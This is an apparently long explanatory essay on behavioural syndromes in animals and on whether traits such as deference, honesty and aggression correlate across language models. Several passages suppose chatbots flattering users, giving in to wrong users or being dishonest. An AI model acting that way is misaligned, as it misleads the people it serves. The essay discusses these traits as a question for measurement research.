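# Behavioural syndromes in animals and the traits of language models

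## What is a behavioural syndrome, and why look for one in language models?

A behavioural syndrome is a set of behaviours that vary together across the individuals of a population. The classic case is the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In 1976 the ethologist Felicity Huntingford reported that the males that were most aggressive towards intruders in the breeding season also tended to be the boldest towards predators at other times of year. This is a little surprising, because rivals and predators pose different problems, and a fish that responded to each separately could easily be aggressive towards one and cautious towards the other. MacKay and Haskell (2015), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, call the study pioneering, and biologists have since found the same link between aggression and boldness in many other species. Han and Dingemanse (2015), in *Effect of diet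 on the structure of animal personality*, describe this link as the most widely documented syndrome.

A similar question arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Some give in to their users more than others, some are more honest, and some are more hostile. Are these traits correlated across models, or does each vary independently?

Biologists use *animal personality* to mean differences in behaviour between individuals that last over time and across contexts. For example, some animals are, on average, more active or more aggressive than others, and remain so. The term refers to this variation, not to an animal's inner life. The usual measure is repeatability (R), the share of the variance in a behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals.

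A *behavioural syndrome* is a correlation between two or more such behaviours across individuals. In *Behavioral syndromes*, an early and influential review, Sih, Bell and Johnson (2004) use the term for a property of a population or species, and *behavioural type* for where an individual falls within it. For example, a stickleback can be of the bold, aggressive type, while the syndrome is the tendency for bolder sticklebacks in its lake to be more aggressive.

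Their definition is broad enough to include a single behaviour that carries over from one situation to another, such as activity with and without predators nearby. Later usage is often narrower. Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, define a syndrome as a correlation between individuals' average level of one behaviour and their average level of others. This narrower sense is the useful one for comparing deference with honesty. The behaviours can be simple measures of movement. In their worked example, which uses tracking data from 35 African elephants, the syndrome is that animals that moved farther on average also spent less time in any one place.

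A behavioural syndrome doesn't require an animal to behave the same way everywhere. In an aggression syndrome, as Sih and colleagues describe it, every individual adjusts its aggression to the situation, but the rank order holds, so the most aggressive animal in one setting is still among the most aggressive in the next, even if it hardly fights there.

Biologists took an interest in syndromes because they can explain behaviour that makes no sense on its own. Streamside salamander larvae that are more active than others when no predator is around are also more active when the water carries the scent of predatory sunfish. The active larvae grow faster, but activity also gets larvae eaten. In one species of fishing spider, some females attack every male that approaches and so never mate. The biologists who documented this suggested that the voracity that helps a young female survive food shortages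 carries over into courtship when she is grown. That hypothesis would be hard to reach by studying courtship alone, and cases like it are why Sih and colleagues advise studying correlated traits "as a package". But traits that seem related do not always correlate. In pigs, a test of "coping style", meant to capture a general way of meeting challenges, failed to predict how aggressively an animal treated an intruder.

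### Consistency, correlation and group differences

Three different findings tend to get mixed up here, in animal research and (as it turns out) in research on models.

Suppose one stickleback attacks intruders vigorously every time somebody tests it, while its neighbour rarely does. This consistency in one behaviour is evidence of personality, but we can't infer from it how either fish behaves towards a predator. *No personality without experience?*, a study of agile frog tadpoles, distinguishes personality, which is repeatability in one behaviour, from a syndrome, which is a correlation between two or more. A syndrome can only form between behaviours that each show personality. If the fish in a lake do not differ lastingly in boldness, for example, there are no lasting differences for their aggression to correlate with.

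In a behavioural syndrome, the correlation between behaviours must come from lasting differences between individuals. Hunger might make a fish bolder and more aggressive for an afternoon, and a dataset with many such afternoons would show the two behaviours rising and falling together even if no fish differed from any other in the long run. The main purpose of the statistical test is to separate lasting differences from passing ones.

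Groups can also differ in their average behaviour. In a thought experiment by MacKay and Haskell, researchers discover a new species living in two places. They repeatedly test each animal's reaction to a predator and to an unfamiliar member of its own species, on a scale from 1 (no response) to 10 (immediate and intense attack). On average, animals from both places attack the predator strongly, but only those from the more crowded place, where food comes in clumps worth defending, also attack their own species strongly. This difference in averages does not show whether, within either population, the individuals most aggressive towards predators are also the most aggressive towards rivals. In the invented data, the two kinds of aggression correlate in one population but not in the other.

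Real animals can show the same pattern as the invented ones. Sih and colleagues cite doctoral work by their co-author Alison Bell, which found that aggression and boldness in sticklebacks were related differently within populations than between them, so population averages alone would have given the wrong relationship for individuals.

### From animals to machines

The proposal to study machines with the methods of animal behaviour is older than today's chatbots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan wondered why only computer scientists studied AI algorithms, and came to think of the work as the study of "behavior in a new ecosystem". He recruited 22 colleagues from fields including economics, anthropology and evolutionary biology, and together they called for a new science. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian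 and colleagues argue that the people who build AI systems mostly measure performance on set tasks, which is a poor way to learn how the systems behave in general. Companies often keep their code and data secret, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs. Even with the code, it can be very hard to predict what a complex system will do. Researchers who study animal behaviour have always worked under roughly these conditions.

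The framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who held that a full explanation of a behaviour has four parts. If a chatbot flatters its users, the *mechanism* is whatever in the network and the conversation triggers the flattery. The *development* is the training that produced it. The *function* is whatever makes it persist, perhaps that users enjoy it and come back. The *evolution* is the line of earlier models and design choices that led to it.

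Rahwan and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of study is more useful for syndromes. A within-machine study follows one machine through different conditions to find what stays constant in its behaviour. A between-machine study compares several machines in the same condition. A test for a syndrome must combine both designs and cover at least two behaviours, measuring many machines repeatedly on each one. The 2019 proposal, which called for research rather than reporting findings, does not go that far. Its examples are mostly systems such as pricing algorithms and driverless cars.

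It does contain a warning about the analogy. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas a software update can spread a change from one driverless car to millions of others overnight. With machines, it is less obvious what counts as an individual or how many independent individuals there are. The way language models work makes both questions harder.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

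A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, typically billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two main stages.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This stage isn't designed to produce any particular character. The text comes from countless people, including polite people, furious people and liars, and to predict it well the network must be able to continue each person's writing in the same manner.

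*Post-training* then turns this general-purpose predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good conversations and reward answers that human raters or other AI systems judge to be better. They use this stage to shape how readily the model refuses a request, admits a mistake or contradicts a user. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

One reason the behaviour still varies is the *system prompt*, a block of text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. The same weights can produce a patient tutor with one system prompt and a blunt code reviewer with another. Such a character is called a *persona*, and it can come from a prompt, further training or direct changes to the model's internal activity. One set of weights can produce many personas because pretraining covered text by many kinds of writer. Post-training makes the helpful assistant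 the default persona but does not remove the others.

The other reason is chance. Most chatbots draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness there is. If the network gives token *i* a score z_i, then at temperature T the probability of choosing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

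where the sum runs over all possible tokens. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. As T rises, less likely tokens get more of a chance.

To look for a syndrome in language models, researchers must decide what corresponds to an individual animal. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) faced this question in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, when they gave personality questionnaires to three of OpenAI's GPT models. A model draws its answers from a distribution learned from the writing of many people, so it might resemble a whole population or a single "average" person. They treated each model as a population and collected 401 sets of answers from each, varying the temperature between 0 and 1. They used a temperature of 0 only once per model, because the answers at that setting would always be the same.

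That choice suited their purpose of checking whether a questionnaire built for humans works on models at all, because nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. It suits comparisons between models less well. For saying that one model is more deferential than another, the natural individual seems to be a model together with a fixed prompt, and the variation in its answers looks more like one fish's variation from day to day than like differences between fish. Defining the individual this way is also a choice, and other definitions can give different results.

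### What the question is, and what hangs on it

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across contexts, whether or not the model has inner experience. Suppose that, over many conversations, model A gives way to its users more often than model B does, so A is more deferential. Is A also likely to be less honest or less aggressive than B?

We need measurements to tell how a language model's deference relates to its honesty and aggression, because it is easy to make up explanations for opposite results. A model that gives way might be less honest, because it agrees with users who are wrong, and less aggressive, because giving way looks like the opposite of picking a fight. But a deferential model might instead admit its mistakes more readily, or turn nasty whenever a user asks it to.

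How good a bet it is depends on the strength of the correlation, and the answer is a bit sobering. Suppose that deference and honesty follow a bivariate normal distribution across models (the two-variable version of the bell curve), with a negative correlation of size r. Pick two models at random. The more deferential one will be the less honest one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

If two traits correlate at r = 0.3 across models, the model that scores higher on one trait also scores higher on the other in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to 67% for r = 0.5 and only about 80% for r = 0.8. A correlation of 0.3 could be real, and a biologist might report it as a syndrome, but it would be a poor predictor of how any particular pair of models compares.

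The same problem with groups can arise in language models. One company's models might be more deferential and less honest on average than another's, even though the two traits are unrelated within each company. Across all the models, deference would then predict dishonesty only because it indicates which company made the model.

If traits are strongly correlated, testing takes less work. Honesty is hard to measure because the tester needs to know what is true and, ideally, what the model has learned about it. It is much easier to check whether a model defers to a user by dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back. If deference and dishonesty were correlated strongly enough, the easier test would give early warning of dishonesty. Otherwise, developers have to measure each trait separately, because they can't infer that a model is honest from a good result on deference.

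Packages would also matter for anyone trying to change a model. Sih and colleagues recall an old point from genetics: if two traits share a genetic basis, selecting for one also shifts the other, sometimes in a harmful direction. The equivalent worry is that a developer trains a model to stop flattering people and gets a more combative model into the bargain. (Or a more honest one, which would be a pleasant surprise.)

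A correlation across models is not enough to establish that two behaviours share a mechanism. Sih and colleagues expect behaviours that do share one to be harder to separate than correlated behaviours with separate mechanisms. Flattery and dishonesty, for example, might correlate across models only because careful companies train against both and careless ones against neither. A test for flattery would then still be informative about dishonesty, but training a model not to flatter would leave it just as dishonest.

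## How do biologists test for a syndrome?

Biologists testing for a syndrome have to separate lasting differences between animals from temporary ones. A single measurement of each behaviour cannot do that, so the standard procedure is to start by measuring each animal several times.

In *Disparate behavioral types in wild and reared juveniles of gilthead seabream*, Sanllehi, Signaroli and colleagues (2023) tested 68 young seabream, a fish that Mediterranean countries catch and farm. They caught 31 in the sea and got 37 from a breeding programme. Each fish lived alone in a tank with a sandy floor and a shelter. After three quiet days, the researchers ran the same five tests every day for four days.

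To measure exploration, the researchers put a toy animal in the tank and recorded how closely the fish approached it. For aggression, they placed a mirror against the tank and counted how often the fish charged at its reflection. For sociability, they put another seabream in an adjacent aquarium. To test boldness, they imitated a predator by disturbing the fish with an aquarium clamp for five seconds, then dropped in food and timed how long the fish took to come out and eat. They measured activity from two hours of video of the fish undisturbed.

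Much of the design is meant to keep one test from affecting the results of another. The researchers used a different toy every day so that it was always new to the fish. They shuffled the order of the exploration, aggression and sociability tests, and always ran the boldness test last because it involved feeding the fish.

### Splitting the variance

The next step is to fit a *mixed model* to each behaviour. This is a statistical model that combines influences common to all the animals with a separate adjustment for each individual. For animal i on occasion j, the score is

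y_ij = μ + βx_ij + a_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the population average, and βx_ij is the effect of anything known that might shift the score, such as whether it is the first day of testing or the fourth. The term a_i is the animal's lasting departure from what the model would otherwise expect, and e_ij is whatever is left over on that occasion. The model treats the a's and the e's as independent draws from two normal distributions with mean zero. The variance of the a's is V_among, and the variance of the e's is V_within. Repeatability is then

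R = V_among / (V_among + V_within).

For aggression, Sanllehi and colleagues estimated V_among at 0.66 and V_within at 0.95, so R = 0.66 / 1.61 = 0.41. Lasting differences between fish account for 41% of the variance in aggression that remains after the adjustments. R is also the expected correlation between two scores from the same fish on different days, so a single mirror session is a fairly weak guide to how aggressive a seabream generally is. The other repeatabilities were 0.25 for boldness, 0.46 for exploration, 0.53 for sociability and 0.54 for activity.

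These values are ordinary for animals. Sanllehi and colleagues compare them with a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), which covered 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species. Repeatability averaged 0.37, and the vast majority of estimates lay between 0.1 and 0.8. Aggression was one of the more repeatable behaviours. Mate preference was one of the least repeatable, so a female that favoured one kind of male might well favour another kind later. Behaviour was more repeatable in the wild than in the laboratory, even though conditions in the wild presumably vary more.

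R can also vary widely between behaviours within one species. *Active crocodiles are less sociable* reports an R of 0.37 for daily activity and 0.13 for sociability, based on ten years of monitoring 118 estuarine crocodiles.

Dochtermann and Royauté (2019) point out in *The mean matters* that a repeatability (R) above 0.5 means most of the variance comes from differences between individuals, but they urge researchers not to rely on this number alone. One reason for caution is that R is a ratio, which rises when animals differ more from each other but also when each animal behaves more consistently. Two populations with the same R can therefore have very different amounts of variation between individuals.

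Farmed seabream were on average more sociable and more active than wild ones, which alone could make the two behaviours correlate across all 68 fish. The model also adjusts for origin, which removes this difference in averages.

However, it doesn't remove every difference between the groups. Wild fish varied much more in aggression than farmed ones, which included no very aggressive or very tame individuals. A single repeatability of 0.41 for both groups together doesn't show this difference.

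### Fitting two behaviours together

To look for a syndrome, researchers put two behaviours into one model. For each behaviour, the model estimates each animal's lasting departure from the population average and the deviation left over on each occasion. The correlation between the lasting departures in the two behaviours is the *among-individual correlation*, r_among, which is the syndrome. The correlation between the leftover deviations is the *within-individual correlation*, r_within.

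*The behaviour–performance continuum*, a review of how behaviour relates to physical ability, has a good example of the difference between among-individual and within-individual correlations. The among-individual correlation shows whether bolder animals are also faster sprinters. The within-individual correlation shows whether an animal sprints faster than usual on days when it is bolder than usual. Either correlation can exist without the other.

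Han and Dingemanse distinguish two causes of within-individual correlations. Animals may adjust several behaviours together as circumstances change, for example when they are hungry. Measurement errors may also be correlated, for example when an observer scores several behaviours too high on some days, which can produce the same pattern even if the animal's behaviour has not changed.

Researchers usually report each correlation with a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right. A common rule is to claim a syndrome only if the interval for r_among excludes zero. Sanllehi and colleagues instead checked whether the model fitted clearly worse when they set the correlations to zero.

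To estimate r_within, researchers also have to pair each measurement of one behaviour with a measurement of the other from the same occasion. In *A behavioural syndrome, but less evidence for a relationship with cognitive traits*, a study of rodents, the researchers could not estimate every within-individual correlation because they had not run all their tests at the same time.

### What a raw correlation mixes together

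We can work out exactly how a correlation between single measurements goes wrong. Each score is the sum of a lasting part and a passing part, leaving aside the known influences. The model assumes that the lasting part of one behaviour is unrelated to the passing part of the other, so the covariance between the two scores is just the sum of the covariances at the two levels:

cov(y_1, y_2) = cov(a_1, a_2) + cov(e_1, e_2).

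Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores turns this into an equation for the raw correlation:

r_raw = r_among × √(R1·R2) + r_within × √((1−R1)(1−R2)).

The raw correlation is therefore a weighted sum of the among-individual and within-individual correlations, with weights that depend on the repeatabilities of the two behaviours. If both behaviours have the average repeatability of 0.37, the among-individual correlation gets a weight of 0.37 and the within-individual correlation a weight of 0.63. For typical animal behaviour, the within-individual correlation, which has nothing to do with syndromes, counts for about 1.7 times as much as the among-individual correlation.

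If two behaviours have R1 = R2 = 0.4, then r_raw = 0.4 × r_among + 0.6 × r_within. In a hypothetical fish population, bolder fish are more aggressive in the long run (r_among = 0.6), but boldness and aggression trade off from day to day within each fish (r_within = −0.3), perhaps because a fish that has spent the morning fighting is tired and stays under cover. The raw correlation is then 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06. A researcher who measured each fish once would probably conclude that boldness and aggression are unrelated, and miss a strong syndrome.

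If there is no syndrome (r_among = 0) but hunger makes both behaviours rise and fall together (r_within = 0.5), the raw correlation is 0.30. A researcher who relied on it would report a syndrome that doesn't exist.

Averaging several measurements of each animal reduces this problem because the passing parts partly cancel out, but it takes a lot of measurements. If the passing parts are independent from one occasion to the next, the correlations between averages in the two cases are as follows.

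| Case | Single measurement | Average of 4 | Average of 10 | True r_among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real syndrome, r_within = −0.3 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| No syndrome, r_within = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 |

Each seabream was measured four times, and the averages would still be well off in both cases. A mixed model fitted to the same data estimates r_among, the correlation among individuals, directly. It uses the variation between each animal's own scores to estimate how much of the correlation is temporary.

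### Two studies of fish

The seabream study found syndromes in two of the ten possible pairs of behaviours, based on clear among-individual correlations. Fish that explored more were also more sociable (r_among = 0.58, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.80) and more active (r_among = 0.65, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.80). The raw correlations were weaker, at 0.26 and 0.42.

The equation accounts for this reasonably well. For exploration and sociability, the within-individual correlation was almost zero, so the raw correlation was a weaker version of the among-individual correlation. The equation gives 0.28, close to the reported 0.26. For exploration and activity, the within-individual correlation was 0.22, which adds about 0.11 to the raw correlation.

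Exploration and boldness also had an among-individual correlation of 0.58, but this is weak evidence of a syndrome because the interval runs from −0.58 to 0.93. The true correlation could be strongly negative or almost perfectly positive. Boldness was the least repeatable of the five behaviours, and when animals have only small lasting differences in a behaviour, it is hard to tell whether those differences correlate with anything else. The same problem affects boldness and aggression, the classic pair from sticklebacks. Their estimated correlation was −0.02, but the interval runs from −0.57 to 0.62, so this is only weak evidence against a link.

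Exploration and aggression look a bit like the hidden syndrome in the worked example. The among-individual correlation was 0.16, the within-individual correlation was −0.17, and the raw correlation was 0.01. But the interval for the among-individual correlation includes zero, so there may be no syndrome.

Time spent outside the shelter counted towards the scores for exploration, sociability and activity, so a fish that hides less than others would score higher on all three. This casts some doubt on the two syndromes, and "exploration" might be the wrong name for what the tests have in common. Martorell-Barceló, Signaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Chronotypes-personality behavioural syndromes in wild marine fish*, used a very similar procedure on 63 pearly razorfish and found that exploration, activity and boldness were correlated.

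In other fish, very little of the raw correlations remained after the separation. In *Effect of Warming on Personality of Mosquitofish (Gambusia affinis) and Medaka Fish*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested 80 mosquitofish and 80 medaka, both small freshwater species. They measured each fish three times for sociability, exploration, boldness and its reaction to a new object. In each species, five of the six raw correlations between these traits were clearly positive.

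But these correlations came mostly from variation within individuals. In medaka, for example, sociability and exploration had a raw correlation of 0.43, a within-individual correlation of 0.47, and an among-individual correlation of 0.01. All six among-individual correlations in medaka were between −0.02 and 0.02. In mosquitofish they ranged from 0.01 to 0.36, and none was distinguishable from zero.

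Temperature probably explains at least some of the within-individual correlation. The researchers kept half the fish at 20 °C throughout and warmed the other half to 25 °C and then 30 °C between rounds of testing. Warmed fish of both species travelled further in the sociability and exploration tests, so their scores on the two tests rose together from one round to the next. Wang and colleagues don't mention adjusting for temperature in the model that separated within-individual from between-individual correlations.

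The study's near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against a syndrome than they appear. The interval for sociability and exploration in medaka runs from −0.46 to 0.50, so a syndrome about as strong as the raw correlation is still possible. The repeatabilities are also strange. All twelve estimates based on distance travelled, across two species and two temperature groups, are 0.333. If we put that value into the equation with medaka's correlations of 0.01 and 0.47, the raw correlation should be about 0.32. Getting the actual value of 0.43 requires a repeatability of around 0.09. If the lasting differences between fish were really that small, three measurements per fish could not reveal much about how those differences were related.

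Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the among-individual correlations were negligible, but their abstract reports a behavioural syndrome based on the positive correlations. Anyone who read only the abstract would count this as another study that found a syndrome.

Boldness and aggression can also be linked temporarily within individuals. *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish* reports a within-individual correlation of 0.26 between the two in fish kept in murky water. The among-individual correlation it reports is between activity and boldness in fish kept in clear water, and it is negative (−0.38).

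### How strong are the correlations in general?

Most published evidence for syndromes consists of raw correlations. *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2012) pooled 105 such correlations among activity, exploration, aggression and risk-taking, one per study, from more than 50 vertebrate species. The average correlation was 0.264 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.316).

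This average is probably too high, because studies that found no correlation, or a negative one, seem to have been harder to publish. Without such a bias, random errors would scatter the results of small studies evenly above and below the average, but too few fell below it. Garamszegi and colleagues used a standard method to fill in the 15 studies that appeared to be missing, which lowered the average to 0.198 (0.138 to 0.257). The false syndrome in the worked example had a raw correlation of 0.30, which is higher than the average published result.

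A study needs at least 198 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a raw correlation as weak as 0.198. The average study had about 45, and only one had enough. Only 40 of the 105 correlations were statistically significant, and Garamszegi and colleagues estimate that 19–25% of the studies may have wrongly concluded that there was no correlation.

Garamszegi and colleagues could not determine the strength of the syndromes behind their average correlation of 0.198, because the studies they pooled had rarely separated among-individual from within-individual correlations. Repeatability averaged 0.477 in the studies where they could obtain it. If the within-individual correlations were zero, the equation would give a typical among-individual correlation of around 0.198 / 0.477, or 0.42. If the two kinds of correlation were about equally strong, it would give about 0.2. If the within-individual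 correlations were stronger, the among-individual correlation would be lower still.

Raw correlations were stronger for more repeatable behaviours, as we would expect if the correlations came mainly from lasting differences between animals. But they were also stronger when researchers ran both tests in the same place, possibly because something about the place affected both scores. If so, part of the correlation came from how researchers measured the behaviours.

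### The dispute over single measurements

Biologists agree that the among-individual correlation defines a syndrome, but they disagree about whether a raw correlation can be used in its place. Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa (2012) argue in *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation'* that it can't, because a raw correlation combines the among-individual and within-individual correlations, and only the first is relevant.

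Garamszegi and Herczeg (2012), in *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components*, replied with practical objections. It is nearly impossible to test an animal for two behaviours at the same moment. If a fish is tested with the mirror at ten and the toy at noon, its state may have changed in between, so a correlation between its momentary departures from its own average is hard to interpret. Separating the levels also takes more animals than most researchers can get. They recommended that, until these problems were solved, researchers correlate the animals' individual scores and report the repeatability of each behaviour.

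The objection about timing fails. If a passing influence such as hunger lasts long enough to affect both tests, it produces a within-individual correlation, which the model can remove if the researcher repeats the pair of tests. If the influence fades before the second test, it doesn't make the scores correlate. Not knowing what causes the within-individual correlation is a reason to separate it out.

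The objection about sample size is stronger. Almost no one tests as many as 198 animals even once, and separating the correlations also requires repeated tests, which are far easier to run on a language model than on a fish. The rodent researchers had between 56 and 96 animals per trait and suspected that this was too few, because several of their among-individual correlations were sizeable but very uncertain. A raw correlation from a small study may have a narrower interval, but it can't substitute for an among-individual correlation because it estimates a different quantity.

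Many researchers use raw correlations anyway. *Terminology use in animal personality research* describes this as taking the "individual gambit", which means assuming, knowingly or not, that the total variation in behaviour is a good enough guide to the differences between individuals. *On the usage of single measurements in behavioural ecology research* (2018), by Niemelä and Dingemanse, addresses the same problem. At the time, more and more studies were correlating behaviour with other traits to explain those differences.

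The gambit is fairly safe if within-individual correlations are close to zero. The raw correlation then has the right sign but is too small, so a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.24 when both behaviours have a repeatability of 0.4. Any raw correlation would then be evidence of a syndrome. But animals tested in the wild differ in how much food they have found recently, and observers make errors that carry over from one test to the next, so biologists have no general reason to expect within-individual correlations near zero.

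In *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, Brommer and Class (2017) checked how well the gambit had worked in practice. They collected 109 pairs of estimates from 30 studies of 22 species, each pairing the raw correlation with the among-individual correlation for the same behaviours. On average, the raw correlation predicted both the sign and the size of the among-individual one reasonably well, although they had expected it to be too weak.

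When two behaviours are equally repeatable, the raw correlation can match the among-individual correlation only if the within-individual correlation matches it too. The average match between raw and among-individual correlations therefore suggests that, on average, behaviours that go together across animals also go together from day to day in the same animal. Perhaps the same hormones are involved in both, but correlated measurement errors could also happen to raise the raw correlations to about the level of the among-individual ones.

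The defenders of raw correlations have a good case about the literature as a whole. Decades of studies with single measurements are still informative about whether syndromes are common and roughly how strong they are. But Dingemanse and his colleagues are right about any particular study, and Brommer and Class agree that their own result does not justify relying on the raw correlation there. Raw correlations can be accurate on average even when individual studies err in both directions, as the medaka and seabream studies do.

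Raw correlations are also safe when both behaviours are very repeatable. At R = 0.9, the two worked cases would give raw correlations of 0.51 and 0.05, close to the true values of 0.6 and 0. But a researcher has to measure at least some animals more than once to know that R is high enough to rely on raw correlations.

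## Why do animal behaviours come in packages, and do the packages last?

An among-individual correlation can show that the bolder sticklebacks in a lake are also more aggressive, but it doesn't show why, or whether the pattern will hold in their descendants or in other lakes. Biologists have mostly debated two explanations for these correlations.

According to the *constraint hypothesis*, the behaviours share a cause inside the animal. A single hormone might affect both, or a single gene might (*pleiotropy*), so neither behaviour can change much without the other. According to the *adaptive hypothesis*, the behaviours have separate causes but occur together because natural selection has favoured certain combinations. Perhaps feeding in the open only benefits a fish that can also drive rivals away from the food.

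It may seem odd that selection can tie together behaviours that have no genes in common. Suppose that one set of genes affects boldness and another affects aggression, and that fish with only one of the two traits tend to die young. The survivors will tend to carry the gene versions for boldness and for aggression together. Geneticists call this association *linkage disequilibrium*. It needs upkeep, because reproduction shuffles genes. If selection stops and the animals mate at random, an association that starts at D_0 shrinks after t generations to

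D_t = (1 − c)^t × D_0,

where c is the rate at which reproduction separates the two genes. For genes on different chromosomes c is 1/2, so half of the association disappears every generation and only an eighth is left after three. For genes very close together on one chromosome c is near zero, and the association can last a long time. Biologists usually count such tight linkage as a constraint.

If constraint explains a correlation between behaviours, related populations should show the same correlation even in different environments, and it should persist under random mating. If adaptation explains it, the correlation should appear only where selection favours the combination, and should fade within a few generations once that selection stops.

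The constraint and adaptation explanations can both be true, as *Adaptive behavioural syndromes due to strategic niche specialization* points out. Selection could easily favour a gene because it affects two behaviours in a useful way. In Tinbergen's terms, constraint concerns mechanism, while adaptation concerns function and evolution.

### Sticklebacks and their predators

Niels Dingemanse and colleagues published a well-known test of the adaptive hypothesis in 2007, using 12 populations of three-spined stickleback. They measured five behaviours in young fish: aggression towards other sticklebacks, general activity, and reactions to new food, new surroundings and altered surroundings. In large ponds with fish-eating predators, the more aggressive fish also tended to be more active and exploratory. In small ponds without predators, the same behaviours were weakly related or unrelated.

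The link between the syndrome and predators is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was found across twelve populations. Comparing only two would not have been enough to establish it, since any two ponds differ in many ways. However, the ponds with predators were also larger, so pond size could also explain the link. *Structural consistency of behavioural syndromes* (2012) cites four stickleback papers that fit the pattern, with syndromes where predation is heavy and none where it is light or absent.

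Also in 2007, Alison Bell and Andrew Sih produced the correlation by experiment. Boldness and aggression became correlated in their sticklebacks only after they exposed the fish to predatory trout. Bell and Sih concluded that the correlation arose both because the trout ate some of the fish, leaving a different mix to measure, and because the survivors changed their behaviour.

This is hard to explain with a simple version of either hypothesis. If a shared cause always tied boldness to aggression, the two would have been correlated before the trout arrived. The fish also hadn't bred, so selection on genes during the experiment can't explain the part of the correlation that came from survivors changing their behaviour.

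In *Non-consumptive effects of predation*, Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2019) estimated sticklebacks' *genetic correlations*, which measure how closely the inherited parts of two traits go together. They compared relatives among fish of known parentage from a high-risk and a low-risk environment, and manipulated how much danger the fish perceived. They expected the correlations to be stronger among fish that perceived more danger, but they weren't. The stronger correlations in wild sticklebacks might instead come from differences in the fishes' surroundings, which a laboratory removes.

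Predators don't explain every difference between populations, either. *Predation risk and abiotic habitat parameters affect personality traits in extremophile populations* compared wild-caught fish of another species, *Poecilia vivipara*, from six lagoons. Boldness and activity were clearly correlated in three, but the overall strength of the correlations was unrelated to predation level or any other measured feature of the lagoons. With only six populations, the study could have detected only a strong relationship. Still, a syndrome that varies from place to place isn't necessarily an adaptation to those places.

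### Genetic evidence for constraint

Suppose a breeder selects animals for behaviour A only, and the average of A shifts by ΔA. Behaviour B is then expected to shift too, by

ΔB = r_G × √(V_B / V_A) × ΔA,

where r_G is the genetic correlation between the behaviours, and V_A and V_B are their inherited variances. This is the *correlated response to selection*. If the variances are equal and r_G is 0.4, moving A by ten points moves B by four. Natural selection has the same side effect, so a population under pressure to become bolder but less aggressive will struggle if the two are positively correlated.

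Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, estimated how much genetic correlations among behaviours limit evolution. They collected 35 sets of genetic variances and correlations from 15 studies of animals, including birds, fish, insects and mammals. For each set they calculated *autonomy*, which is 1 if the correlations don't hinder a population's response to selection and 0 if they make some changes impossible. The average was 0.67, so the correlations reduced the capacity to respond by about a third. Roughly comparable figures were 0.87 for body shape and 0.82 for life-history traits, such as age at first breeding.

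This is evidence that syndromes can slow evolution, but not that the constraint hypothesis is right. Linkage disequilibrium also produces genetic correlations, and while these last, selection on one behaviour also changes the other. Dochtermann and Dingemanse propose a different test, which is to breed against the correlation. If aggressive animals are usually bold, the researcher breeds from those that are both very aggressive and very shy. The correlation should break down if past selection built it up through linkage disequilibrium, but resist change if it comes from pleiotropy, where the same genes affect both behaviours.

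The best evidence for constraint comes from a field cricket, *Gryllus integer*. Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, collected about 50 females from each of four populations in California, Arizona and New Mexico, some of them more than 1,500 km apart. They bred the crickets in the laboratory and tested 946 descendants over three generations. They timed how long each cricket took to leave an artificial burrow, tracked its movements in an open arena, and then tracked them again on paper soaked in diluted gecko droppings. (Leopard geckos eat crickets.)

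The populations differed in their average behaviour but shared three main patterns of genetic correlation. In one of these patterns, more active crickets also left the burrow sooner and were more likely to ignore the smell of geckos. The differences between populations mostly followed these shared patterns, as we would expect if the syndrome had influenced the direction of their evolution.

Royauté and colleagues then tested whether the correlations faded. They mated crickets at random within each population, so correlations that depended on past selection should have roughly halved each generation. The average genetic correlation was 0.36 in the second generation and 0.38 in the third, whereas the adaptive hypothesis predicted a drop to 0.18. By their own scale this is moderate evidence, and they had no replicate lines on which to repeat the test.

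The populations differed more than the summary suggests. Royauté and colleagues found the combination of behaviours with the most genetic variation in each population, then compared these combinations between populations on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The six comparisons gave 0.89, 0.77, 0.59, 0.38, 0.24 and 0.23, and only the top two were statistically clear. The three lowest all involve the crickets from Las Cruces in New Mexico, whose variation lay mostly along a different one of the three shared patterns. The populations seem to share a set of possible packages, but the dominant one can differ between them.

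Royauté and colleagues think it unlikely that all four populations share a pattern because they faced the same selection. Climate, predators and parasites vary between the sites, and neighbouring populations were not the most similar. This evidence and the pattern's persistence under random mating make constraint the better explanation for these crickets. For sticklebacks, the evidence points more towards adaptation and experience, and there is no obvious reason one explanation should fit every species.

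### Changing a hormone

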